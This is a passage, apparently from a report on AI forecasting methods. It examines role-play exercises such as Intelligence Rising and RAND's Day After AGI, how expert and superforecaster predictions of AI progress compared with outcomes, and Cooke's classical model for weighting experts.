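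A participant in the Forethought study thought that thousands of AI workers might slow one another down by creating more code for the others to review. Participant 10 in the 2025 study suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do research that would cost $1,000,000 in salaries. If so, a company could gain more by keeping its best model for its own research than by selling access to it. Participant 18 said that academics who talk about an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". That risk might affect what they tell a survey.

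A few interviews are enough to discover such causes, but not to learn how many researchers believe in them or how much they matter. Survey organisers could find out by asking about them in a questionnaire, as FRI did when it turned LEAP panellists' descriptions of AI's limitations into forecasting questions. For instance, they could ask a random sample of ESPAI respondents how much longer it would take to interpret an experiment if AI had written all the code.

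## Role-play in Intelligence Rising and RAND's Day After AGI exercises

Researchers run role-playing games to see what people choose when they face a rival, have little time and know only part of what is going on. For example, a player who heads an AI company may have to decide with a few minutes left whether to release its best model or keep it for the company's own use, while another team may be about to overtake the company and may be lying about its plans. Field and colleagues asked researchers what AI companies would do with their best models, but those researchers could answer calmly, and their answers didn't affect what anyone else did.

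These choices can expose assumptions that an expert would not think to mention. Suppose an expert tells an interviewer that companies would keep an agreement to slow down AI development. Then, in a game, she signs one for her company but breaks it after hearing a rumour that a rival is secretly doing the same. Her answer and her choice may be consistent, because her answer may have included an unstated assumption that companies could check on one another.

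### One turn of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a game about a race between countries and companies to build advanced AI. It grew out of loosely structured exercises that researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began in 2017. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes the early versions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games of a later version, played between September 2020 and July 2024.

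The game has four teams, usually of two or three people each: the American government, the Chinese government, an American technology company such as Alphabet, and a Chinese one such as Tencent. Each turn covers two years. Every team has a budget and scores for soft power (influence), hard power (military force) and cyber power. It also has a capacity for AI research, which represents its researchers, data and computing power.

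Teams spend this capacity on a technology tree, a chart of which advances must come before others. One branch covers AI that understands language and the world, and the other covers AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. At the fourth and highest level, a team can build "radically transformative AI", whose effect on society the designers compare to that of farming and the steam engine.

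A turn might go like this:

1. The teams negotiate, openly or in private. The American government offers Alphabet favourable regulation if it develops autonomous weapons.
2. Each team writes down up to two policy actions of any kind and divides its research capacity among the technologies on the tree. It can keep either choice secret. Alphabet opens research centres in Europe and Africa, while China secretly orders a cyber operation to steal Alphabet's research.
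3. All teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have chosen.
4. The facilitator works out the results, using the teams' scores, dice and personal judgement.
5. The facilitator describes the new state of the world, including any harm from new AI products and a score for global stability.

When a team deploys radically transformative AI, it rolls dice to find out whether the system is safe. If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system gives everyone a bad ending. For example, if each system had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending would be 80% with one team, 64% with two and 51% with three.

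The rules are the designers' written model of AI progress. In the 2020 version, a team rolled one die for each unit of AI talent it assigned to a project. If a project needed at least one six, a team with one unit would have a 17% chance of success and a team with four units would have 52%. Anyone who disagrees about how much talent matters can see this assumption and change it. But no rulebook covers every action that players might invent, so the facilitator also relies on an implicit model, which Avin and colleagues call a "world model".

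### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

The published findings are the reflections of Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher, who helped design the game and ran the 43 sessions. They wrote the paper with Alexander Saeri, who later led the MIT Delphi study. The three facilitators had a form to fill in after each game but completed it for only 17 games. Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from their own games as a reminder. Each then listed what policymakers need to know, what kept happening in the games, and how their own views had changed. They grouped their answers in a session that Saeri led.

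The study is therefore closer to a group interview with three experts than to a count of events in 43 games, and it describes most of its results with words like "often" and "usually". The facilitators had also exchanged lessons for years, and they acknowledge that their impressions are not independent.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies almost always raced one another when their research was public. Companies stressed to governments that safety was important but often put off their own safety work. American and Chinese companies usually sided with their own governments. In quite a few games, the side that had fallen behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. In around a third of the most recent games, China used force against Taiwan, mainly to gain control of its chip factories.

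Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together in only a few games. In those games, the facilitator sometimes asked each team privately whether it was keeping the agreement, and usually at least one was not. The best endings came when states built trust early and made agreements they could verify, or when teams paused before reaching the highest level of the tree. But no team that was ready to deploy its most advanced system held back because of safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game.

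That last result is striking because many players already worried about AI risk. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at effective altruism conferences. However, the games averaged less than five hours. Unlike a real company, a team could know which turn was its last, and if it held back then, it might never get another chance to deploy.

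The games also changed the facilitators' views. They became much more worried that an AI race could lead to war between the United States and China, because the losing side may see the winner's AI as a threat to its existence. They also became more willing to accept China winning the race, provided that an agreement guaranteed the independence of Western states. Both changes may come from learning how rivals react, or from repeatedly watching fictional wars break out, which makes a real one easier to imagine. LEAP has a similar problem, because its panellists may change their forecasts just from answering repeated surveys about AI.

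One change in the designers' views, about the pace of AI progress, has better support from outside the game. In 2019, they deliberately made AI advance faster in the game than their median estimates, so that players would consider rapid progress possible. By 2024, they thought the game's pace had been more accurate than their estimates.

### When the rules produce the result

Some of the patterns that the facilitators saw follow at least partly from rules or rulings of their own:

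| Pattern in the games | What encouraged it |
|---|---|
| Companies moved faster than governments could regulate | The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted early |
| Governments neglected future problems | Each team had only two policy actions per turn |
| American elections disrupted long-term plans | Elections took place every two turns, with dice helping to decide the winner |
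| China took over companies more easily than the United States did | Facilitators made American takeovers pass extra tests, such as opposition in Congress |

The designers had reasons for these rules. Social media companies, for instance, operated for over a decade before governments seriously tried to regulate them. Those reasons are evidence that governments will be slow to regulate AI, but playing the game 43 times adds little further evidence, because the designers had already built slow regulation into it.

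A rule that rewards speed can produce a race whatever the players believe. Imagine a game in which a company can deploy its AI now or spend another turn testing it. If it waits, its rival will deploy a safe system first. The company wins only by deploying first without causing a catastrophe, and any other ending counts as a loss. Olga thinks that deploying now carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and Pavel thinks it carries 90%. Their chances of winning are:

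| | Deploy now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Olga | 90% | 0% |
| Pavel | 10% | 0% |

Both should deploy, so an observer who sees them race can't tell that Pavel expects a catastrophe. Now suppose that a win scores 1 point, losing to the rival scores 0 and a catastrophe scores −1. Olga expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points from deploying, while Pavel expects 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Olga should still deploy but Pavel should wait, so under these rules an observer can learn something about their beliefs from their choices.

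Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe Intelligence Rising as implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain is another's loss, although in some endings everyone loses. States can win by accumulating military or cyber power, and a player may care less about a fictional catastrophe than about winning. This makes it hard to tell how much of the racing came from players' beliefs about how companies and governments behave, and how much from their wish to win the game.

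### The Two Moonshots exercise

RAND's Day After AGI exercises are much shorter and rely less on rules. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions in which 10 to 16 people, without any preparation, face a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They usually play members of the Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. After an expert briefs them, they discuss options prepared by their fictional staff and recommend what the president should do. The crisis then changes, usually for the worse, and they do it again. Notetakers record the discussion.

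RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, which took more than 1,400 hours of players' time. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now reports hundreds of runs.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) covers six runs of one scenario. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

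Participants first had to judge whether either claim was credible. They wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself and to have a framework for working with AI companies before a crisis. They also argued about what was holding the companies back. Many favoured more investment and looser energy regulation, and some saw opportunities to give companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

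Participants' advice depended partly on which danger worried them most. Those who cared more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to speed up American development or hinder China's, while those who put safety first were more willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

### Definitions, time and advice

Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Smith and colleagues note that some definitions require AI to match humans at every intellectual task, while others emphasise its ability to reach superhuman levels quickly. Two invented participants, Ines and Karl, illustrate how the choice of definition can affect the advice.

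Ines uses the human-level definition. She thinks a rival could catch up within a year, and businesses and armed forces would need years to make full use of the technology. She therefore believes the government has months to act, and recommends testing the company's claim and following the usual procedures. Karl thinks of AGI as a system that will soon improve far beyond human ability, so he believes a lead of a few weeks could become permanent. He recommends emergency support for the company within days. The two may agree completely about what the company has built and how much it matters to stay ahead of China.

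Similarly, Predd and colleagues found that participants who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would require the government to bypass its normal processes. In Two Moonshots, advice to the president varied with the definition of AGI, much as dates in ESPAI differed by decades depending on the definition of full automation.

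A questionnaire with one definition would have hidden this part of participants' implicit models. The exercise also suggests that a crux for people like Ines and Karl is whether the first country to develop AGI would still be ahead a year later. But it doesn't show whether participants settled on a definition or a policy first. Someone who already wanted to outcompete China might choose a definition that makes the matter urgent. RAND could partly check this by having participants, before they hear the scenario, write down their definition and their estimate of the time available.

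Participants' choices also depended on their beliefs in other exercises in the series. In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and participants don't know whether China, terrorists or an AI system outside human control is responsible. Participants who suspected China wanted to prepare for a conflict near Taiwan, while those who suspected a rogue AI system wanted to work with China to lock down computer networks. The government could hardly do both, so participants looked for measures that would help in every case, such as better protection for power and water systems.

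*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 people about a pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus. Recommendations again depended on a few judgements, including whether AI makes biological weapons somewhat easier to develop or changes the threat completely.

The exercises are weaker evidence of what a real government would do. The 50 participants in the four Robot Insurgency runs were 17 current or former officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In one run, nine of the twelve participants were junior analysts. RAND also wrote the options that participants discussed, and changed them slightly between runs to sharpen the discussion. The notetakers looked specifically for capabilities and plans that the government might need, including ones that participants only implied, so it is not surprising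 that each report lists them.

Girven describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". The exercises can serve that aim even if no real president would follow the advice. If participants repeatedly ask who could verify a company's claim to have built AGI, and nobody knows, they have found a gap in the government's preparations, whether or not China ever starts a $200 billion programme.

### Pleasing the organisers and playing for drama

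Players may behave as they think the organisers want. Intelligence Rising exists partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and most players probably know this. In almost every game, at least one team championed AI safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that these teams may have been expressing their own views or cynically trying to gain soft power within the game.

Psychologists call such behaviour a demand effect. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, discusses it in relation to other role-play experiments. He cites earlier research that found little evidence that people try to help experimenters confirm their theories, and suggested that they mainly want to look good. That is only partly reassuring here, because a player at a conference full of people who worry about AI can look good by championing safety.

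The role also affects what people believe. Avin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made different forecasts from the same data depending on the role they were assigned, and another in which players interpreted their briefing in their own side's favour. A player who argues for military action as secretary of defence may oppose it as soon as the game ends. Avin and colleagues recommend larger and more varied groups, which reduce the influence of any one player's bias but don't remove the influence of the roles.

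Role-play is also less accurate when players represent people they know little about. Most Intelligence Rising players came from Europe or the United States, and many felt less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. Even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one. The facilitators report that, in the games, China usually acted more predictably than the United States and took safety at least as seriously. This may reflect how Western players who care about AI safety imagine a sensible government, rather than how China would behave.

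Games also encourage dramatic choices, because an invasion makes a better story than another round of talks and no one is really harmed. In the early version of Intelligence Rising, the designers asked players to be realistic but not too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one in ten of a player's actions should be something the player thought had a 10% chance of happening. This rule is sensible because it makes unlikely actions about as common in the game as the player expects them to be in reality. But if four teams each take two policy actions per turn for five turns, the game has 40 policy actions. If each has a 10% chance of being an unlikely one, the chance of at least one unlikely action in the game is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or more than 98%. A surprising event in a single game is therefore weak evidence that such an event is likely.

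The facilitator's influence may be the hardest to remove. A facilitator who expects agreements to fail may make cheating easier without noticing, and players will then learn not to trust agreements. The designers have mostly tried to make these judgements visible. They put more of the technology into written rules, followed new research and compared experiences. In the early version, they also held a discussion after each game, in which players could object to rulings. These discussions can reveal rulings that players find absurd, but not mistaken beliefs that players share with the facilitator. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that the three facilitators were similar in age, gender and academic background, and would like other teams to build and run their own games.

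### Predicting real conflicts with role-play

The best evidence that role-play can predict decisions comes from Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher who tested it on real conflicts. Three groups predicted which decision the parties had made. One was made up of students using their own judgement, and another of experts in game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose. The third group, mostly students, acted out the parties' roles, and the decision they reached counted as their forecast.

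Green's first study covered six conflicts, including a pay dispute between the owners and players of American football teams. Armstrong analysed the five in which the parties interacted. Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement for Forecasting*, added three conflicts of types that game theorists preferred. The shares of correct forecasts were:

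| | Five conflicts | Eight conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Students' own judgement | 27% | 32% |
| Game theorists | 28% | 31% |
| Students in role-play | 61% | 62% |

Guessing at random would have been right 28% of the time in the first five conflicts, so neither the students' judgement nor the game theorists' expertise improved on chance. Green's *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* compared 106 forecasts by experts of other kinds with 169 by novices and found that neither group did much better than guessing.

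Imagining the roles does not seem to be enough. In *Role Thinking*, Green collected 101 forecasts from people who considered how each party would see the situation but did not act it out. According to Avin and colleagues, such forecasts are poor because it is too hard for one person to work out how several parties with different goals will respond to one another. When each person plays only one role, the group works out the interaction by acting it out.

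Role-play improved forecasts more for some conflicts than for others. It raised the share of correct forecasts from 5% to 75% for a conflict about a distribution plan, but from 5% to only 29% for one involving a group of artists. The second study had 105 role-play forecasts, but they covered just eight conflicts, which is a small sample. Armstrong did check whether any one conflict was responsible for the earlier result. Whichever of the five he removed, role-players were right at least 56% of the time and game theorists at most 33%.

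Armstrong also considered whether Green had chosen conflicts that were unusually hard to judge, which would have made role-play look better by comparison. But role-play roughly halved the errors in both the three easiest and the three hardest conflicts. Armstrong was not neutral, since he had encouraged Green's work and later published with him, but he called for people who believe in game theory to repeat the experiments.

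Running a role-play many times can also produce a probability. In an earlier study, Armstrong and a colleague used the method on a negotiation between a publisher and a forecasting institute over journal royalties. Unaided judgement gave a 12% chance that the contract would end, and role-play gave 42%. The contract did end, so both methods had favoured the wrong outcome, but role-play had the better Brier score (0.34 against 0.77).

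### Why the results may not carry over to AI

In races to build advanced AI, as in Green's conflicts, several parties have opposing aims, and each one's best choice depends on what the others do. Avin and colleagues think role-play suits AI for this reason.

However, Green's role-players already knew who the parties to each conflict were and what they were arguing about, so they only had to work out what the parties would decide. In Intelligence Rising, the outcome also depends on which technologies work, how soon they arrive and whether they are safe. Players can't discover any of this by negotiating, so the designers supply it through the technology tree and the dice. Even a perfect prediction of how governments would respond to AGI in 2030 would not help players predict whether AGI will exist by then.

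Green could also compare each forecast with what had happened. Nobody can yet do this for a race to AGI, and the race may involve companies and leaders that nobody has thought to put in the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues later noted that the version they designed in 2020 concentrated on large companies, whereas smaller firms had produced many of the leading AI systems.

Green's results offer even less support for using the RAND exercises as forecasts. Role-play had its clearest advantage when people acted out both sides of a conflict. Green's first study included one case without such interaction, a decision about a product called Panalba, and the game theorists did better than the role-players on it. In the RAND exercises, all the participants sit on the American side, and RAND's designers decide in advance what China does.

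### Randomly varying the scenario

Organisers can measure how much a detail of a scenario affects players' choices by randomly assigning teams to versions that differ in that detail. Max Lamparth and colleagues did this in a crisis game in which teams of national security experts faced a fictional confrontation between the United States and China. ESPAI measures the effect of its wording in the same way.

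This design would help separate causes that are mixed together in Intelligence Rising and Two Moonshots, though it would not make the players more like real presidents or the crisis more like a real one. The designers of Intelligence Rising could give half the groups a rule under which all teams win together if AI is safe, and see whether companies still race. RAND could tell half its groups that AGI means human-level ability and the other half that it means rapid self-improvement. If the second half recommended more aggressive action, the definition would have changed their advice.

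The organisers would have to count groups rather than people, because members of a group influence one another. Six runs of Two Moonshots would then give only three results for each definition. If three of the six groups would recommend emergency action whatever definition they received, the chance that all three would get the self-improvement version is 1 in 20. With ten groups, five of which would recommend emergency action anyway, the chance that all five would get that version is 1 in 252. Real results would probably be less clear-cut. If four of the five groups with the self-improvement definition chose emergency action and only one of the five with the other definition did, a difference at least that large in the same direction would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

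## How experts' predictions have compared with events

Nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI by 2050 or human extinction by 2100. But many people who made such forecasts also answered questions about the next few years, and the answers to some of those questions are now known.

### The persuasion tournament's first 38 results

The first results from the XPT appeared in September 2025, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. They cover 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects including AI, renewable energy and nuclear weapons.

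Superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate overall when specialists were scored only on questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring about the same as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

Individual superforecasters and specialists did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That may have been enough to beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

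On AI, both groups expected too little. These are the probabilities they gave to the results that AI systems actually reached:

| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

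Each ratio measures how strongly a result favours the specialists. Suppose a reader first thinks the two groups are equally likely to have the better view of AI progress. After the MATH result, the odds are 2.3 to 1 in favour of the specialists. If the first three results are independent, the reader can multiply their ratios, and the odds become about 17 to 1.

The three results are probably far from independent, because progress in the same language models raised all three scores. A forecaster who underestimated that progress would have been wrong about all three for the same reason. If the results count as one piece of evidence, the odds are only between 2 and 3.5 to 1, depending on which result the reader uses. The right figure lies between those odds and the odds for three independent results. Adding the Olympiad raises the same problem.

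The climate results give another reason for caution, because specialists were less accurate than superforecasters on climate technology, though more accurate on AI. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. The AI and climate specialists were different groups, but perhaps people in every field tend to be optimistic about its technology, and the optimistic forecasts happened to be closer to the outcome in AI.

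Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in 2021 in which professional forecasters predicted that the best score on the MATH benchmark would be 12.7% by June 2022. Many thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, but the actual score was far higher. The XPT began in June 2022, so its participants could have learned from this error, but their forecasts were still too low. Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023 were much better. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU result at the 66th.

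Forecasts for 2025 were also closer, at least among people who already expected rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were:

| | Starting value | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
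| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Although these forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI, they underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from the starting value, which used an old figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that the correct starting value, for the end of 2024, was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most about $19 billion even from the correct starting value.

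### ESPAI's milestones

In 2016, ESPAI respondents also gave dates for 32 narrower milestones. They expected many of them within ten years, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* pointed out that the results would show how reliable individual experts were. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the milestones in 2023 against the respondents' median dates:

| Status in 2023 | Milestones |
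|---|---|
| Reached four or five years early (6) | Simple Python programs, transcribing speech, making a 3D model from a video, answering open-ended factual questions, answering questions with no definite answer, explaining a game-playing AI's moves |
| Reached within a year of the date (5) | Poker, school history essays, sorting long lists, answering simple factual questions, grouping unfamiliar objects |
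| Due by 2023 but not reached (6) | Translation, phone banking, StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, folding laundry |
| Due later and not reached (15) | Best-selling novels, publishable mathematics, Lego assembly, a 5-kilometre race and others |

AI reached six milestones earlier than forecast and was late on six others, so Alexander saw no consistent bias. However, by 2023, a milestone forecast for 2026 could have come early but could not yet be late. The eleven milestones due by 2023 are a fairer test, and AI had reached five of them. If the dates were right, AI should have reached about half of them or slightly more, so this is still a good result.

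The 2022 respondents did much worse on the same list. By 2023 AI had reached nine of the 32 milestones, all before the respondents' median dates. Any milestone reached by then had to be early, because the earliest median date was 2024. But respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. If they were well calibrated, about three of the 32 should have come that early.

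Three of the nine milestones had already been reached when the survey went out. For example, an AI system had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but the median respondent expected this in 2027. Some respondents may have assumed that a listed milestone meant something harder than what AI had already done. That can't explain the errors on five other milestones, which respondents expected to take between four and ten years and which ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey ended. Because a single product reached all five, these errors are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than five independent errors would be.

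Alexander suggests that many respondents judged how hard a task sounded and turned "fairly hard" into "about six years". That estimate would have been right in 2016 for a task that AI learned in 2022 or 2023, but badly wrong if repeated in 2022. The survey answers partly fit this explanation. Over the six years between surveys, the median milestone date moved three years later, whereas it would have moved six if respondents had kept giving the same number of years.

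The results also depend on who decides that AI has reached a milestone. Alexander marks transcribing speech and making a 3D model from a video as reached in his table for the 2016 survey, but as not reached in his table for the 2022 survey. If neither counted as reached, the number of early milestones in the first survey would drop from six to four. He also dates school essays to 2023, the year the 2016 respondents predicted, but writes elsewhere in the article that AI began writing them in 2022.

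Some milestones are hard to judge because of their wording. Translating "as well as" a fluent amateur could refer to translation between English and French or between any two languages. A chatbot can give a convincing explanation of a chess program's move, but the explanation may not be the real reason for the move. Even the poker milestone, which all three judges accepted, requires play good enough to win the World Series of Poker, but the AI had beaten a former champion in a separate match.

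For another nine of the unreached milestones, the median forecast in 2016 was 2026. Among the milestones with later dates, the largest error may turn out to be in mathematics. Respondents in 2016 expected AI to match the best competitors in the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest, in 2051. Those surveyed in 2022 expected this in 2027. AI's gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 suggests that 2051 was much too late, although the Olympiad is a different contest.

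### Early results from the expert panel

LEAP is only about a year and a half old, but AI progress has already outpaced some of its forecasts. At the end of 2025, panellists predicted the best score AI would reach on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute says the final answer can therefore be no lower than 33%.

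The forecast was clearly wrong, but the size of the jump is less certain, because GPT-5.2's score came from only 15 problems, of which it solved five. Its true success rate on similar problems could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. A reader of FRI's post also pointed out that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem but had solved three between them. By that count, GPT-5.2 added two problems to what AI could already do.

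In spring 2026, panellists also forecast METR's 80% time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times people on a set of software tasks. The 80% horizon is the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was then 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public.

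The question stays open until the end of December 2026, but the experts' forecasts already imply that progress will follow its long-run trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an essay by a METR researcher, reports that horizons doubled slightly less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. If they double every seven months, 1.5 hours in early May becomes about 3.3 hours by the end of December, almost exactly the experts' answer. More recent progress had been faster. In December 2025, METR measured an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The researcher had based her own 2026 forecasts on the long-run trend, and a month later she thought them much too low.

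METR's measurements are also very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. The 80% horizon should be somewhat easier to measure because METR's tasks are still hard enough to test models at that standard, as Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Even so, a result of 3 or 4 hours would not show precisely how accurate the forecast was.

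A third early result comes from ForecastBench, a test on which people and AI systems predict the same events. According to Good Judgment, in a survey published in February 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on the test in 2028, while experts expected this in 2030 and the public in 2033. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* came out that July. It relies partly on a preliminary ranking that includes a model once 225 of its predictions have resolved, usually after about ten days.

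If the result holds, all three groups' predictions were too late. But Good Judgment, whose business depends on superforecasters, disputes the comparison. Its main objection, described in *The copier line*, is that the human scores come from a single round in July 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that most of the questions resolved so far were short-term. Neither objection shows that people are still better, but both make it doubtful that the matter is settled.

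Forecasts of faster AI research have led to a similar dispute. In November 2026, METR published a study of Anthropic based on internal company data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. His forecast was probably too low, though the top of his range meets the bottom of METR's.

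Outsiders cannot check this result properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warns that its measure covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the improvement. The same month, Naam used data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts based on METR's chart predicted. Forecasters may therefore have underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how well it would do at work.

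### Always about twenty years away

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked at 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the middle of the twentieth century. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like both non-experts' predictions and older ones that had already failed. Alexander describes a similar rule, Platt's Law, which says that forecasters usually predict 30 years. A date 20 or 30 years away is near enough to interest an audience, and the forecaster will probably have retired before anyone can check the prediction.

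The evidence that predicted dates stay a fixed distance in the future is limited. The 95 predictions span more than half a century, an average of only one or two a year. They also come from people who chose to state a date in public, and someone who expects human-level AI in 200 years, or has no idea when it will arrive, is less likely to do so. Armstrong and Sotala also had to turn statements about different kinds of AI, some of them vague, into single dates.

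Later surveys only partly fit the pattern. In ESPAI's last two rounds, respondents expected HLMI in 24 and then 18 years, within Armstrong and Sotala's range. But the expected date moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, whereas it would have moved eight years later if respondents had always expected HLMI in the same number of years.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 of ESPAI's 2016 respondents to find out whether individuals keep to their answers, and could match 49 of them to their earlier responses. In 2016, the 49 as a group had given HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2062. A little over three years later, they put that date at 2076. If they had kept predicting HLMI the same number of years away, the date would have moved by only three years, but the sample is so small that the whole 14-year change could be chance.

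Over the same period, the date from separate samples of researchers moved only from 2058 to 2060. Most researchers could have kept the same opinion, or many could have changed their minds in opposite directions. LEAP's repeated question about AI's impact is better evidence of how much individuals change their answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that most stayed within one level of their earlier answer. Stable forecasts aren't necessarily accurate, because a person who gives the same date in 2016 and 2026 may have a good model or may have ignored ten years of evidence.

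### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

If some experts are better forecasters than others, a survey should perhaps give them more weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to do this, the classical model, which he set out in a 1991 book. Researchers have used it in fields such as nuclear safety and volcanology. It works like this:

1. The analysts choose test questions from the experts' field. They know the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not.
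2. For each question, every expert gives three quantiles, at 5%, 50% and 95%.
3. The analysts count how many true answers fall into each of the four intervals between and outside these values. For a well-calibrated expert, the long-run shares are 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.
4. They calculate a calibration score, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck.
5. They multiply it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Experts whose calibration falls below a chosen minimum get no weight.

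Suppose three experts answer ten test questions, and the minimum for calibration is 0.05:

| | Lowest 5% | 5–50% | 50–95% | Highest 5% | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.68 | 1.5 | 75% |
| Hana | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Gus | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0% |

To get the calibration score, the analysts first calculate

2 × number of questions × the sum of *s* × ln(*s* ÷ *p*) over the four intervals,

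where *s* is the share of true answers in an interval and *p* is the share expected there. This comes to 1.5 for Fay and 15 for Gus. On a standard chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom, a perfectly calibrated expert would get 1.5 or more about 68% of the time, but 15 or more only 0.2% of the time.

Gus gives the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true answers fall outside them, so he is overconfident and gets no weight. Fay and Hana are equally well calibrated, but Fay's ranges are narrower, so she gets three times Hana's weight. Suppose Fay gives AGI by 2040 a 20% chance, Hana gives it 40% and Gus gives it 90%. Their average is 50% with equal weights, but 0.75 × 20% + 0.25 × 40% = 25% with Cooke's weights.

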